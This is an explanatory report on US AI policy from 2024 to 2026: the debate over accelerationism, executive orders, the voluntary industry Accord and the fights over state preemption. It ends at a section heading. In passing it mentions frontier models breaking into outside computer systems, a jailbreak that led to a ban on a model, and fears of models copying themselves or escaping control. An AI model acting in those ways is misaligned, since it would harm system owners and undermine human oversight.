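# Has AI safety lost the political battle to accelerationism in the United States since 2024?

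## The dispute and the main answers to it

AI safety is the effort to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including harm from systems that people can no longer control. Some of that effort is technical research, but in American politics the term mostly refers to a campaign for binding rules on the companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time. Accelerationists want those companies to go as fast as they can, with little regulation. Some accelerationists chose that name, and opponents have applied it to others. Since 2024 commentators have argued over whether the accelerationists have beaten the safety advocates. Their answers depend largely on when they were writing and what they would count as a defeat.

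Concern about the dangers of AI predates the political dispute. It developed among academics and internet writers, and then within the overlapping movements of the Rationalists, who set out to improve human reasoning, and effective altruism, which tries to calculate how to do the most good. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought it to a wide readership in 2014 with *Superintelligence*. Ben Landau-Taylor's detailed and somewhat hostile *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025) describes the money and careers that followed. Open Philanthropy, the main funder of effective altruist groups, gave the RAND Corporation $10.5 million in 2023 for work on AI governance and also funded many small policy groups. Little of this happened in public. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the field preferred closed-door meetings, partly for fear that public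 attention would set off a race to build the technology.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas describe an angry response from researchers in AI ethics, who thought the letter focused on speculative dangers and neglected harms the industry was already causing. No lab paused, but policymakers in Washington took notice. In May Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate hearing that the government should license powerful models. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held closed forums on AI that autumn, and in October President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government.

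### The case that safety lost

The economist Tyler Cowen (2023), in *By Pausing AI, We'd Only Be Hurting Ourselves*, opposed the pause within days. He thought it would politicize AI, harm national security and drive talent out of American companies. He went further in a May 2024 Bloomberg column, reprinted by FA Magazine, which opens by calling that May "the month that the AI safety movement died".

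Cowen dated the movement's peak to the pause letter, which "got nowhere". In Congress, Schumer's working group had just issued guidance for federal policy that gave a lot of support to research and development and repeatedly stressed keeping the American lead. Cowen thought lawmakers would rather live with the risks of American AI than face Chinese systems with no American counterweight, a lesson he believed they had learned from the early history of Covid. AI companies were also pressing ahead. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all released major upgrades that spring, and Cowen expected competition to bring more.

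Cowen also found little alarm among people who ought to feel it. Stock markets were at new highs, and top scientists were not publishing models of the end of the world in *Science* or *Nature*. The economist Daron Acemoglu, who had signed the pause letter, had since estimated that AI would raise world output only modestly. Bostrom had grown more optimistic, and his institute at Oxford had closed. The remaining obstacle to AI was hundreds of state bills, and Cowen noted that such rushes to legislate usually end in a federal regime that is "not too onerous". He did not think any of this was bad for safety in the ordinary sense, because people had made printing presses and computers safer by using them and fixing what went wrong, and he expected the same of AI.

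Some parts of this argument are stronger than others. The Senate guidance is real evidence, but only about the Senate. Stock prices are much weaker evidence, because someone who expects AI to become enormously powerful, and then dangerous, should also expect AI companies to make a great deal of money first. Matthew Yglesias (2026) gave roughly this reply in September 2026, when Cowen was challenging people worried about AI risk to turn their fears into investable predictions. The tips Yglesias had heard from them were mostly bullish, such as "buy Nvidia". Cowen also calls the state bills the biggest current obstacle to AI development, but safety advocates had backed some of the most important ones, which counts against the claim that their movement is dead.

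Cowen put the claim more narrowly on his blog, Marginal Revolution. In *The death of the AI safety movement?*, he wrote that safety work would continue in government and companies, but that "AI safetyism" had peaked as an intellectual movement. That is easier to defend than the claim that the movement has died, but also easier to refute, since a higher peak later would disprove it.

In his later columns, Cowen made a different argument, about technology and foreign rivals. In March 2026, in a piece listed on The Free Press' *Tyler Cowen* page, he granted that governments might be tempted to put brakes on AI but objected that America's enemies would not. That summer, when a friend asked what could stop or significantly slow the technology, he answered, "Not much." He allowed that there might be a bubble and large AI companies might go bankrupt, but he thought the foundations would survive,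 as Amazon and Google survived the dot-com crash. This argument could hold even if safety advocates were winning elections, so it only slightly supports what he said in 2024.

Accelerationists had a political program before the 2024 election. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the greatest threat to technology start-ups and said American technological supremacy was as important as any other political issue. The two run the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), and that same month they explained why they were backing Donald Trump. After Trump won, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future.

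Tyler Johnston, an opponent of the firm, writes in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* (2026) that it helped launch a $100 million super PAC (a committee that may spend without limit on elections but may not give to candidates), that its former partners took key government posts, and that it successfully pushed for an executive order against state AI laws. Those are gains in access and personnel, plus one order that a later president could revoke. They may also have been less secure than they looked in January. By June, Mike Masnick, who writes the technology blog Techdirt, was arguing that Trump was "shutting down AI" and that the investors had really wanted access and power.

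Landau-Taylor's essay instead blames the failure on the movement's own strategy. People who feared an AI race supplied it with money, staff and conviction. Peter Thiel, the first investor in the AI company DeepMind, met its founder at an event run by the institute of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who did most to start the movement. OpenAI's founders drew on Yudkowsky's arguments about how powerful AI could be, and Open Philanthropy directed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. Dario and Daniela Amodei then left OpenAI, citing safety ideas, and founded a rival, Anthropic. Landau-Taylor expects lobbying to repeat the mistake. He argues that a government that comes to believe AI is all-powerful will not regulate it to a halt but "will drive research and development for military purposes". He also does not think delay would help, because it would do so only if American institutions were improving,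 and he thinks they are getting worse.

The essay is awkward evidence of political defeat, because Landau-Taylor concedes that the "AI Doomers", his name for the movement, "have done very well at taking power". He complains that power will not get them what they want. His argument about delay also has a gap. Many people who want to slow AI down want time for technical research on controlling it, and that research accumulates whether or not governments get any wiser. Landau-Taylor mentions this motive but argues almost entirely about institutions.

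### The case that safety did not lose

Safety advocates give a different account of the same years. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed multi-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. California's governor vetoed one safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024 but signed a lighter one, SB 53, a year later, and New York followed with the RAISE Act. Polls show that the public is uneasy about AI. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, while super PACs friendly to the industry struggled to turn their spending into victories. Public First, a safety network that Anthropic funds, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

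The morning after the midterms, Shakeel Hashim (2026) predicted in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Congress would pass a law in the first months of 2027 with tough safety standards, mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models. Hashim reasons that large majorities need fewer compromises and that members who watched the industry's money fail will fear it less. The president would still have to sign, and Hashim thinks a humbled Trump might. Laura Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, also considered the midterms a success for advocates of regulation but found it unclear how much AI had swayed the votes for Congress. Hashim agrees that this was not "the AI election". His forecast extrapolates from one election night, much as Cowen's column did from one Senate document.

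Events in September 2026 give the advocates some further support, since few people organize against a movement they believe is finished. On September 8 an Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a widely shared warning about AI. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, describes weeks of press coverage and calls from lawmakers for regulation, followed by a counterattack. He gathered more than 10,000 Twitter posts and sorted them into nine lines of attack, including claims that effective altruism is a "doomer cult" and that safety belongs to the "woke left". All nine spiked after the resignation. Many of the loudest accounts had ties to a16z, industry political groups or the White House, though some had no known ties at all. Trump himself posted that fears of AI taking over the world were "a HOAX", and critics quoted by Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’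 went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, called the administration's attacks a distraction from growing public concern. Keyword searches can identify who is posting the attacks but not whom they persuade, though Johnston, a critic of the industry, thought the campaign was working in many ways.

Anton Leicht's *Failing the Future*, written in spring 2026 before the midterms and addressed to people who want AI soon, argues that the accelerationists' own position is weak. Leicht says their central request has been for government to leave AI alone, and that the purest form of this request was "empty" preemption, a federal override of state laws with no federal law to replace them. Neither a moratorium nor substantive regulation passed. Leicht calls this a draw, and a poor one for a side whose allies held the White House and both chambers of Congress.

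Leicht thinks the draw cannot last. Accelerationists who deny that any rules are needed cannot also propose good ones, so other people will write the rules that eventually pass. Meanwhile, careless companies will cause visible harm, and voters will notice it sooner than the benefits. He expects populists on the left and right to attack AI in the 2028 presidential primaries, when moderates will have no record to defend. His main example is Leading the Future, the super PAC network that a16z's founders helped to fund. It targeted Alex Bores, a New York legislator responsible for the state's fairly moderate safety law, and the attacks raised his profile and brought in donations. Leicht admitted that Bores might lose anyway, but argued that a campaign of intimidation needs clear victories, and people were disputing who had gained from this one.

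He proposes that the industry back a real law in 2027, with outside oversight of AI developers and help for workers, so that moderates have a policy to campaign on. He also warns the safety side that "right now, we’re all losing," and that it should not mistake a rival's losses for its own gains.

Many safety advocates would agree with him about that. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in the spring of 2026, largely lists the movement's own failures. A march in San Francisco against the AI race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. When researchers asked 17 prominent safety experts about the field's big mistakes, their main complaints were that it was insular and argued too theoretically. One of them, Daniel Filan, remarked that if people terrified of climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong".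 Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that the safety movement would never match the industry's money unless it allied itself with people angry about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers. Leicht opposes that alliance because he expects catastrophic risk to be left out of whatever law those allies demand. McCoy replies that Congress will act one way or another, and the constituencies that turn up will shape what it does. In one poll, extinction ranked last among the public's worries about AI, which is awkward for both men because it means the movement needs allies who are likely to want something else.

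### The case against counting two sides

*The AI safety debate is confusing*, a public radio guide by Katie McQue (2026), describes the debate as "not a clash between two opposing sides". Dean Ball's changing positions support this description. He opposed SB 1047 in 2024, then became the main staff drafter of Trump's AI Action Plan. After leaving the White House, he supported SB 53, having been impressed by a new generation of models. He told the podcast 80,000 Hours that he was "a regulation sceptic and techno-optimist" who nonetheless worried about where AI might lead. He fears that early rules could lock society into a bad arrangement and bring about the outcome they were meant to prevent. He therefore favors measures that would be worth having on almost any view of the future, such as those that make products more reliable as well as catastrophes less likely.

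In 2026 Ball wrote in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that he had drawn "a firm line in the sand" against some of the government's actions toward the AI industry. According to Ball's *Biography*, he has been a visiting fellow at the conservative Heritage Foundation and an adviser to METR, a group that tests AI models and was a target of the September backlash. According to the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), he has since gone to work for OpenAI, so his views are now those of an employee of a company with a stake in the dispute.

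Kate Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, counts six groups where most accounts have two.

| Faction | Aims and methods |
|---|---|
| Tech Right | Wants one federal law to override the states; holds that regulation entrenches big companies and helps China; funds Leading the Future |
| AI Safety | Wants binding rules on frontier developers now, with both parties behind them; funds Public First |
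| AI Populists | Object to who controls AI more than to the technology; try to make the industry's money toxic to candidates |
| MAGA Populists | Distrust Big Tech from the right; turned against data centers as voters, without a super PAC |
| AI Ethics | Has influence on policy but does no election spending |
| Pragmatists | Work on the text of bills and stay out of campaigns |

These divisions affect how wins are counted. Election trackers group the AI Populists and the AI Safety faction together as "pro-safety", but Gage points out that the two have different aims. A populist who beats an industry candidate over a data center has hurt the Tech Right, but whether that helps people worried about losing control of AI depends on what the winner does next. The right is just as mixed. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes conservatives who fear for workers, families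 and local communities, and who propose limits on children's use of chatbots or on data centers. Humans First says it speaks for Trump's base, but a source familiar with the administration told Axios, for *AI scrambles the political map* (2026), that nobody in the group had any influence in the White House.

AI companies do not fall clearly on one side either. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to Leading the Future, but in September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, joined Anthropic's Dario Amodei in endorsing ways of "pacing" frontier development. Judd Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, calls Amodei's remedies "relatively toothless" and sees no substantive sign that Anthropic is holding back its own models. Connor Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues more generally that the movement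 that did most to spread the fear of AI has grown too close to the companies building it. Matthew Petti, a libertarian writing in Reason, agrees that the labs and the doomers share their basic beliefs, but concludes that safety rules would hand the technology to an unaccountable monopoly. If these critics are right, an Anthropic-funded victory over OpenAI-funded candidates partly reflects a quarrel within one industry.

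Elon Musk is hard to classify as either a safety advocate or an accelerationist, because he fears AI and is building it as fast as he can. He signed an open letter on AI safety months before he helped found OpenAI. In 2023 he signed the pause letter and started his own AI company. He supported SB 1047, but he also spent heavily to elect Trump, whose administration set about undoing laws of that kind. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* grouped him with Andreessen and Thiel, against populists such as Steve Bannon. Yet in September 2026 he said on a podcast that "the danger of AI is very significant at this point" and that people should believe the Anthropic and OpenAI staff who called their own models dangerous.

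### What would separate the answers

These accounts differ on points that can be checked, starting with what the executive branch does. If safety has lost, the White House should keep favoring speed even after models show dangerous abilities. Officials demanding tests or delaying releases would be evidence against that, but their motives would matter too, because Landau-Taylor predicted that the government would take control of AI to gain power for itself.

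Laws are a more objective test. Cowen expected the rush of state bills to end in a mild federal regime, while Leicht expected a stalemate that would eventually turn against the industry. The number of bills introduced matters less than which statutes survive vetoes, lawsuits and preemption, and how much those statutes still require of developers.

The last test is what voters reward. Candidates who take the industry's side may lose because of it or for other reasons. Voters who do punish the industry may be worried about catastrophe or about a nearby data center, and only the first motive would make the result a victory for AI safety.

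## Did the White House reject AI safety?

Donald Trump promised during his 2024 campaign to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, and he revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The repeal is the first evidence for the claim that AI safety lost in Washington, and how strong that evidence is depends on what the order had made companies do.

### What ended in January 2025

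Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defense. It directed the Commerce Department to require regular reports from companies developing the largest models. The interim threshold for reporting was 10²⁶ computing operations used in training, more than any known model had used when Biden signed the order. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

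Companies had to report their training plans, who held each model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how they protected those weights from theft. They also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Until the government wrote its own guidance, this meant the results of any tests a company had run for certain dangers, including whether a model could help with biological weapons, find software flaws or copy itself. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

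None of this gave officials a licensing system or any other way to stop a release, so a company could report alarming results and still sell the model. The Commerce Department sent its first demands in early 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September, but had not finished it when Trump took office. The revocation ended a young reporting system that was the only binding federal rule written for frontier developers. Three days later, Trump ordered agencies to remove other barriers to American leadership in AI, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*.

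The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day of the revocation. R1 nearly matched OpenAI's best public model in mathematics and coding, and anyone could download it. DeepSeek said the final training run of the underlying model cost less than $6 million. A week later Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. Trump called R1 a wake-up call. Opponents of regulation had long said that rules would let China take the lead, and the American lead now looked too small to risk.

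R1 does not explain the revocation, which Trump had promised months earlier. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also drew a different policy conclusion from R1, arguing that it showed the need for tighter export controls on chips, which restrain the AI industry. Filing reports would have taken a lab little time, so the race with China was a weak reason for dropping the reporting rule.

That February, Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said the future "will be won by building" rather than by hand-wringing, and by building he meant power plants and chip factories (The Washington Times, 2025). He added that safety concerns do not all go "out the window", and that his point was about focus. The dangers he described were mostly hostile governments stealing or misusing AI. He also suggested that when large companies ask for safety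 rules, governments should ask who would benefit.

Accelerationists got the speech they had hoped for. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the free-market R Street Institute, praised "a full-throated rejection" of European precaution and a vision of "permissionless innovation", in which people may try new technology without asking first. *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, described a widening rift over the technology's future and critics who feared where it could lead. Amodei called the summit as a whole a missed opportunity. Neither camp paid much attention to the caveat, which committed Vance to nothing but left room for a policy on AI as a security threat.

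### What the administration kept

Biden's Commerce Department had set up an AI Safety Institute to test frontier models. In June 2025 Trump's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The center kept testing models, and Lutnick told it to make voluntary agreements with AI companies and to assess the risks of cyberattacks and of biological and chemical weapons. That autumn it also used the institute's methods in the competition with China, publishing tests that judged DeepSeek's models weaker and easier to hijack than American ones.

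Trump's AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. Most of it was about cutting red tape, building data centers and exporting American technology, but it also contained items that safety researchers had wanted for years. It recommended federal research on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), controlling AI systems and making them robust. It also called for the government to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. One biosecurity item, which closely followed Order 14110, would require institutions with federal research money to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders.

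These were only recommendations, and the same administration had asked Congress to cut the budget of the National Science Foundation, one of the agencies meant to carry out the recommended research, by more than half. Still, an administration that thought catastrophic risk was nonsense would have had no reason to include them.

The White House did try to stop work on AI bias. On the day it released the plan, Trump signed an order on "woke AI" that lets federal agencies buy only language models that meet his standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The plan also called for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guide to AI risk. Biden's order had covered both civil rights and biological weapons, but Trump's officials treated the two differently. People who study discrimination by AI systems lost much more in 2025 than people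 who study whether a model can help build a weapon.

The White House's relations with the safety movement got worse. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about his fear of the systems his company was building. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a frenzy of state regulation that hurt start-ups. Amodei replied that Anthropic had praised the Action Plan, held a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million and would prefer a federal standard to state ones. He added that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had backed, exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

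That exemption is a good answer to the charge about start-ups, but it does not settle whether Anthropic gains when its large rivals have to meet standards it already meets. Sacks also had interests as an investor. By the end of 2025 his side was clearly ahead inside the White House, and that December Trump signed an order against state AI laws.

### The turn in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model strikingly good at breaking into computer systems. Within weeks Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, talked about vetting new models "just like an FDA drug" (quoted in Just Security). Officials drafted an order that would have asked companies for 90 days' access to their models before release. Trump pulled it hours before the signing ceremony in May, over concerns that it could slow American companies in the race with China. Defense One (2026) also reports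 industry complaints of overregulation.

Trump signed a lighter version on June 2. Under the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the scheme authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) took this to mean officials wanted to see the models without formally approving them, and called the result "more favorable to industry".

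Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to ban foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's new Mythos 5 model. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal institute, describes the ban as "chaotic". Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, and they did not return until July 1. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the ban was apparently triggered by Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model past its safeguards. The decision was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold. Transformer called the result "the worst version" of a licensing regime and could not tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to crush a company they disliked.

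The legal basis was shaky. According to an essay for the Harvard Law Review, the export rules are a "strained fit" for officials' apparent theory that letting a foreigner use a model counts as an export. A Biden-era rule would have put model weights on the control list directly, but Trump's Commerce Department had rescinded it in May 2025.

Next, OpenAI limited the June 26 launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, which Altman called "bad news". Biden's order had never delayed a model, but the Trump administration did not clear GPT-5.6 for wide release until July 8. By then, some people in an industry that had bet heavily on Trump were yearning for Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

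Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August and would not publish it. In September, the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), organized by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), urged Trump to release it. A month later, Adam Conner was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models the framework covered and who had been allowed to read it.

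Altman and Amodei called for a slower pace that same September, after models had been breaking into outside systems. Trump dismissed the worry and vowed not to "stifle" the technology. But on September 29 he gathered OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia at the White House, where they signed a one-page Accord on Super Intelligence, his name for AI.

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the terms of the agreement. Each company promises to monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of its models and to make sure they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator each check that the controls work, and an independent board committee receives the reports.

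*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the document "morally binding" and admired the "tremendous self-policing". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance praised the choice to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. None of them offered the slowdown that the company leaders had raised.

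The Accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and each company will "aim" to have its board committee meet by then. The pledges remain voluntary. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

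### Safety under the name of security

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for members of Congress in July, describes a shift from AI safety, such as aligning systems with human values, to AI security, such as protection against cyberattacks. A comparison of the measures gives mixed support to the idea that much of the substance of AI safety survived under a different name.

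| | Order 14110 (2023–25) | June 2026 order | Accord and December deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Mandatory reports to the government on training, security and red-teaming | None required; developers may ask whether a model is covered | Reports go to a committee of the company's own board |
| Testing before release | No duty to test; companies reported the tests they had run | Up to 30 days of government access, with a classified test of hacking ability | Companies monitor models in training and use; no test that a model must pass |
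| Outside checks | Officials received the reports; no auditor required | NSA and other agencies | Auditor or evaluator chosen by the company |
| Legal force | Binding under the Defense Production Act, until revoked | Voluntary; disclaims licensing | None |

The 2026 measures go further than Biden's did on testing and outside checks. Government testers can now examine a model themselves before release, whereas Order 14110 mostly gave officials the company's own account. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* calls the June order "a sturdier foundation for model review" for this reason, though it criticizes the order for not being binding. But the June test covers only hacking, not biological weapons or self-copying, both of which companies had to report on under Biden.

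The Accord fills some of that gap, since it covers biological and chemical threats. It also restores alignment, which had dropped out of federal policy by July. Its promise that models will not break into systems on their own is about losing control of AI. Trump signed the Accord in the same month that he called the fear of losing control a hoax.

Some measures described as security have little to do with safety. Three days after the June order, Trump signed a memorandum on getting the most advanced models to national security staff quickly. It requires those systems to be "steerable, and controllable", but Landau-Taylor predicted that a frightened government would want faster military adoption.

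The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a plainer case, because officials treated a developer's limits on the use of its model as the danger. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a divided appeals court accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A California court had found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

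That history makes it reasonable to suspect that the June withdrawal was punishment. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article by Conner for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, warns that officials could also secretly demand political changes to a model as a condition of release, or favor a company in which the president's family has invested. These abuses are hypothetical, and Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The delay of GPT-5.6 is also evidence against a simple vendetta, because OpenAI, whose president helps fund Leading the Future, was on much better terms with the administration. But OpenAI got a request while Anthropic got an order, and without a published standard, outsiders can't tell whether the two models deserved different treatment.

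The objection to secrecy is harder to answer. Classifying a hacking test is defensible because publishing it could teach attackers what to try. That does not justify hiding the rules on which models qualify and how long a review may last. Companies, Congress and voters need those rules to tell whether a decision was made for safety or as a favor.

The measures are voluntary as written, as the objection says, but less so in practice. After June 12 any developer knew what the government might do to a company that displeased it, and Conner argues that this made the scheme voluntary "in name only". But the pressure may not last. A Just Security essay on the June order argues that the courts would quickly block a permit system that had no plausible basis in statute, and the export rules are a doubtful substitute. Companies complied in June and July, so those episodes are poor evidence of what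 a judge would allow. A later president could also drop the June order as quickly as Trump dropped Biden's.

After models showed dangerous abilities in 2026, the White House did not consistently keep favoring speed. It held back models from two leading companies, which no earlier administration had done. Safety advocates can fairly cite this against the claim that they lost the executive branch for good. But they had asked for binding public rules, and instead officials who mostly despise them decide at their own discretion. The Accord is even weaker. If an auditor finds in 2027 that a company's controls do not work, the finding goes to the company's own board, and no law requires the board to stop anything.

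## Who won the fight over state AI laws?

Biden's reporting rule is gone and only voluntary pledges have replaced it, so the binding American rules written for frontier developers are state laws. California's SB 53 took effect at the start of 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Since 2025 the industry's allies have been trying to get Washington to override such laws, and so far they have failed. Safety advocates often cite that failure as their biggest win, but other people did much of the work of blocking the override, and the surviving laws require much less than the advocates first wanted.

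### The argument over preemption

Free-market think tanks were arguing for preemption before Trump returned to office. In May 2024 Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute proposed a "learning period" moratorium, in which governments would hold off on new AI rules until they understood the technology better. State legislators introduced about a thousand AI bills in the first months of 2025, and supporters of preemption warned of fifty conflicting sets of rules. They argued that because developers sell the same model in every state, they would have to build for the strictest one, and California would in effect set the rules for the whole country. They also argued that Google could afford the lawyers but a start-up could not, and that China would catch up in the meantime.

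In March 2026, the White House adopted much of this in a legislative framework. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the framework calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. It would also stop states from penalizing developers for other people's unlawful use of their models.

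The interstate argument is a good reason for Congress to write a law, but a weaker reason for courts to strike down state ones. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, though nearly all the farms affected were in other states. The rulebook argument has some force against Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which covered many kinds of business that use AI in decisions about jobs, loans or housing. It has little force against the frontier laws in California and New York, which closely resemble each other and mostly exempt smaller companies. A company that has already written down its safety procedures loses almost no ground to China by publishing them.

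Opponents of preemption mainly object that Congress has nothing to replace state laws with. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from a Washington security think tank, describes the states as laboratories whose experiments could guide a federal statute. A moratorium on state laws would end those experiments before Congress had used the results.

### How the vote came to be 99–1

In May 2025 the House passed Trump's budget bill by one vote. The bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban to fit the Senate's budget rules. Under his version, states would have to stop regulating AI to get certain federal broadband money.

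The revolt that followed came largely from the right. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia congresswoman then close to Trump, had voted for the House bill but said she had not known the moratorium was in it. She threatened to vote against the bill if it came back to the House with the moratorium. Seventeen Republican governors asked the Senate to drop the moratorium. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri opposed it there, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, campaigned against it on his podcast as a gift to Big Tech.

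Cruz then made a deal with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican whose state, Tennessee, protects musicians from AI copies of their voices. The moratorium would last five years and spare laws on child safety and artists' likenesses, provided those laws put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Critics pointed out that this condition could cancel the exemption. Blackburn abandoned the deal a day after it became public and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in an amendment to remove the moratorium. Cruz no longer had the votes to save it, so he and the other backers also voted to remove it, leaving Thom Tillis of North Carolina as the only senator to vote no.

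The 99–1 vote therefore overstates support for AI safety. Senators cast it once the outcome was settled and nobody had anything to gain by defending the moratorium. A day or two earlier, the outcome had depended on a few Republicans in a Senate where their party held 53 seats. Most of those Republicans were also talking about states' rights and about protecting children and country singers. Groups worried about AI catastrophe had also lobbied against the moratorium, but they could not have beaten it alone.

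The coalition's most persuasive witnesses were parents who said chatbots had harmed their children. In 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. The parents of a 16-year-old Californian brought a similar suit against OpenAI in August 2025, and Hawley had parents from both families testify to a Senate subcommittee the next month. California passed a law on companion chatbots that October. Hawley also joined Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, on the GUARD Act. The act is meant to shield children from chatbots, according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026).

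These cases did a lot to make preemption unpopular, but they have protected child-safety laws better than laws on frontier AI. Under the White House framework, states are explicitly free to enforce general child-protection laws but should not regulate AI development. If that compromise satisfies the parents and the populists, safety advocates will have fewer allies in defending SB 53.

### The defense bill and the executive order

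The White House tried again in November 2025, this time through the annual defense bill, which Congress always passes. House Republican leaders backed the attempt. Senate Majority Leader John Thune was doubtful, telling the Washington Examiner that "both sides are kind of dug in" (*Thune casts doubt on AI moratorium pushed by White House*). Florida Governor Ron DeSantis called the idea a subsidy to Big Tech and soon after proposed his own state AI rules, including parental controls on chatbots. Congress left the provision out of the bill.

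Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes its main tools. The attorney general must form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is challenging state AI laws in court. States with laws the administration considers "onerous" lose access to the broadband money left over after building networks. The order also led the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to propose a statement arguing that federal law already overrides a statute like Colorado's where the two conflict.

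A president can tell federal lawyers to sue and can try to attach conditions to grants, but a state law stays in force until a court blocks it, Congress overrides it or the state changes it. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, has made this point at every stage, and EPIC told the FTC that the agency also lacked authority to preempt state law. As of late November 2026, the FTC's statement was still a proposal, and neither its theory nor the task force had led to a court ruling.

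The administration can claim some credit for Colorado's retreat from its AI Act. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the act, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mostly on giving people notice. EPIC said it removed "many important safety and testing requirements." But Polis had expressed doubts about the original act when he signed it in 2024, and the legislature had already postponed it in 2025, months before Trump's order. The lawsuits probably sped up a retreat that had already begun. California and New York, whose laws matter more to the safety movement, have not retreated.

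### Preemption in exchange for a federal law

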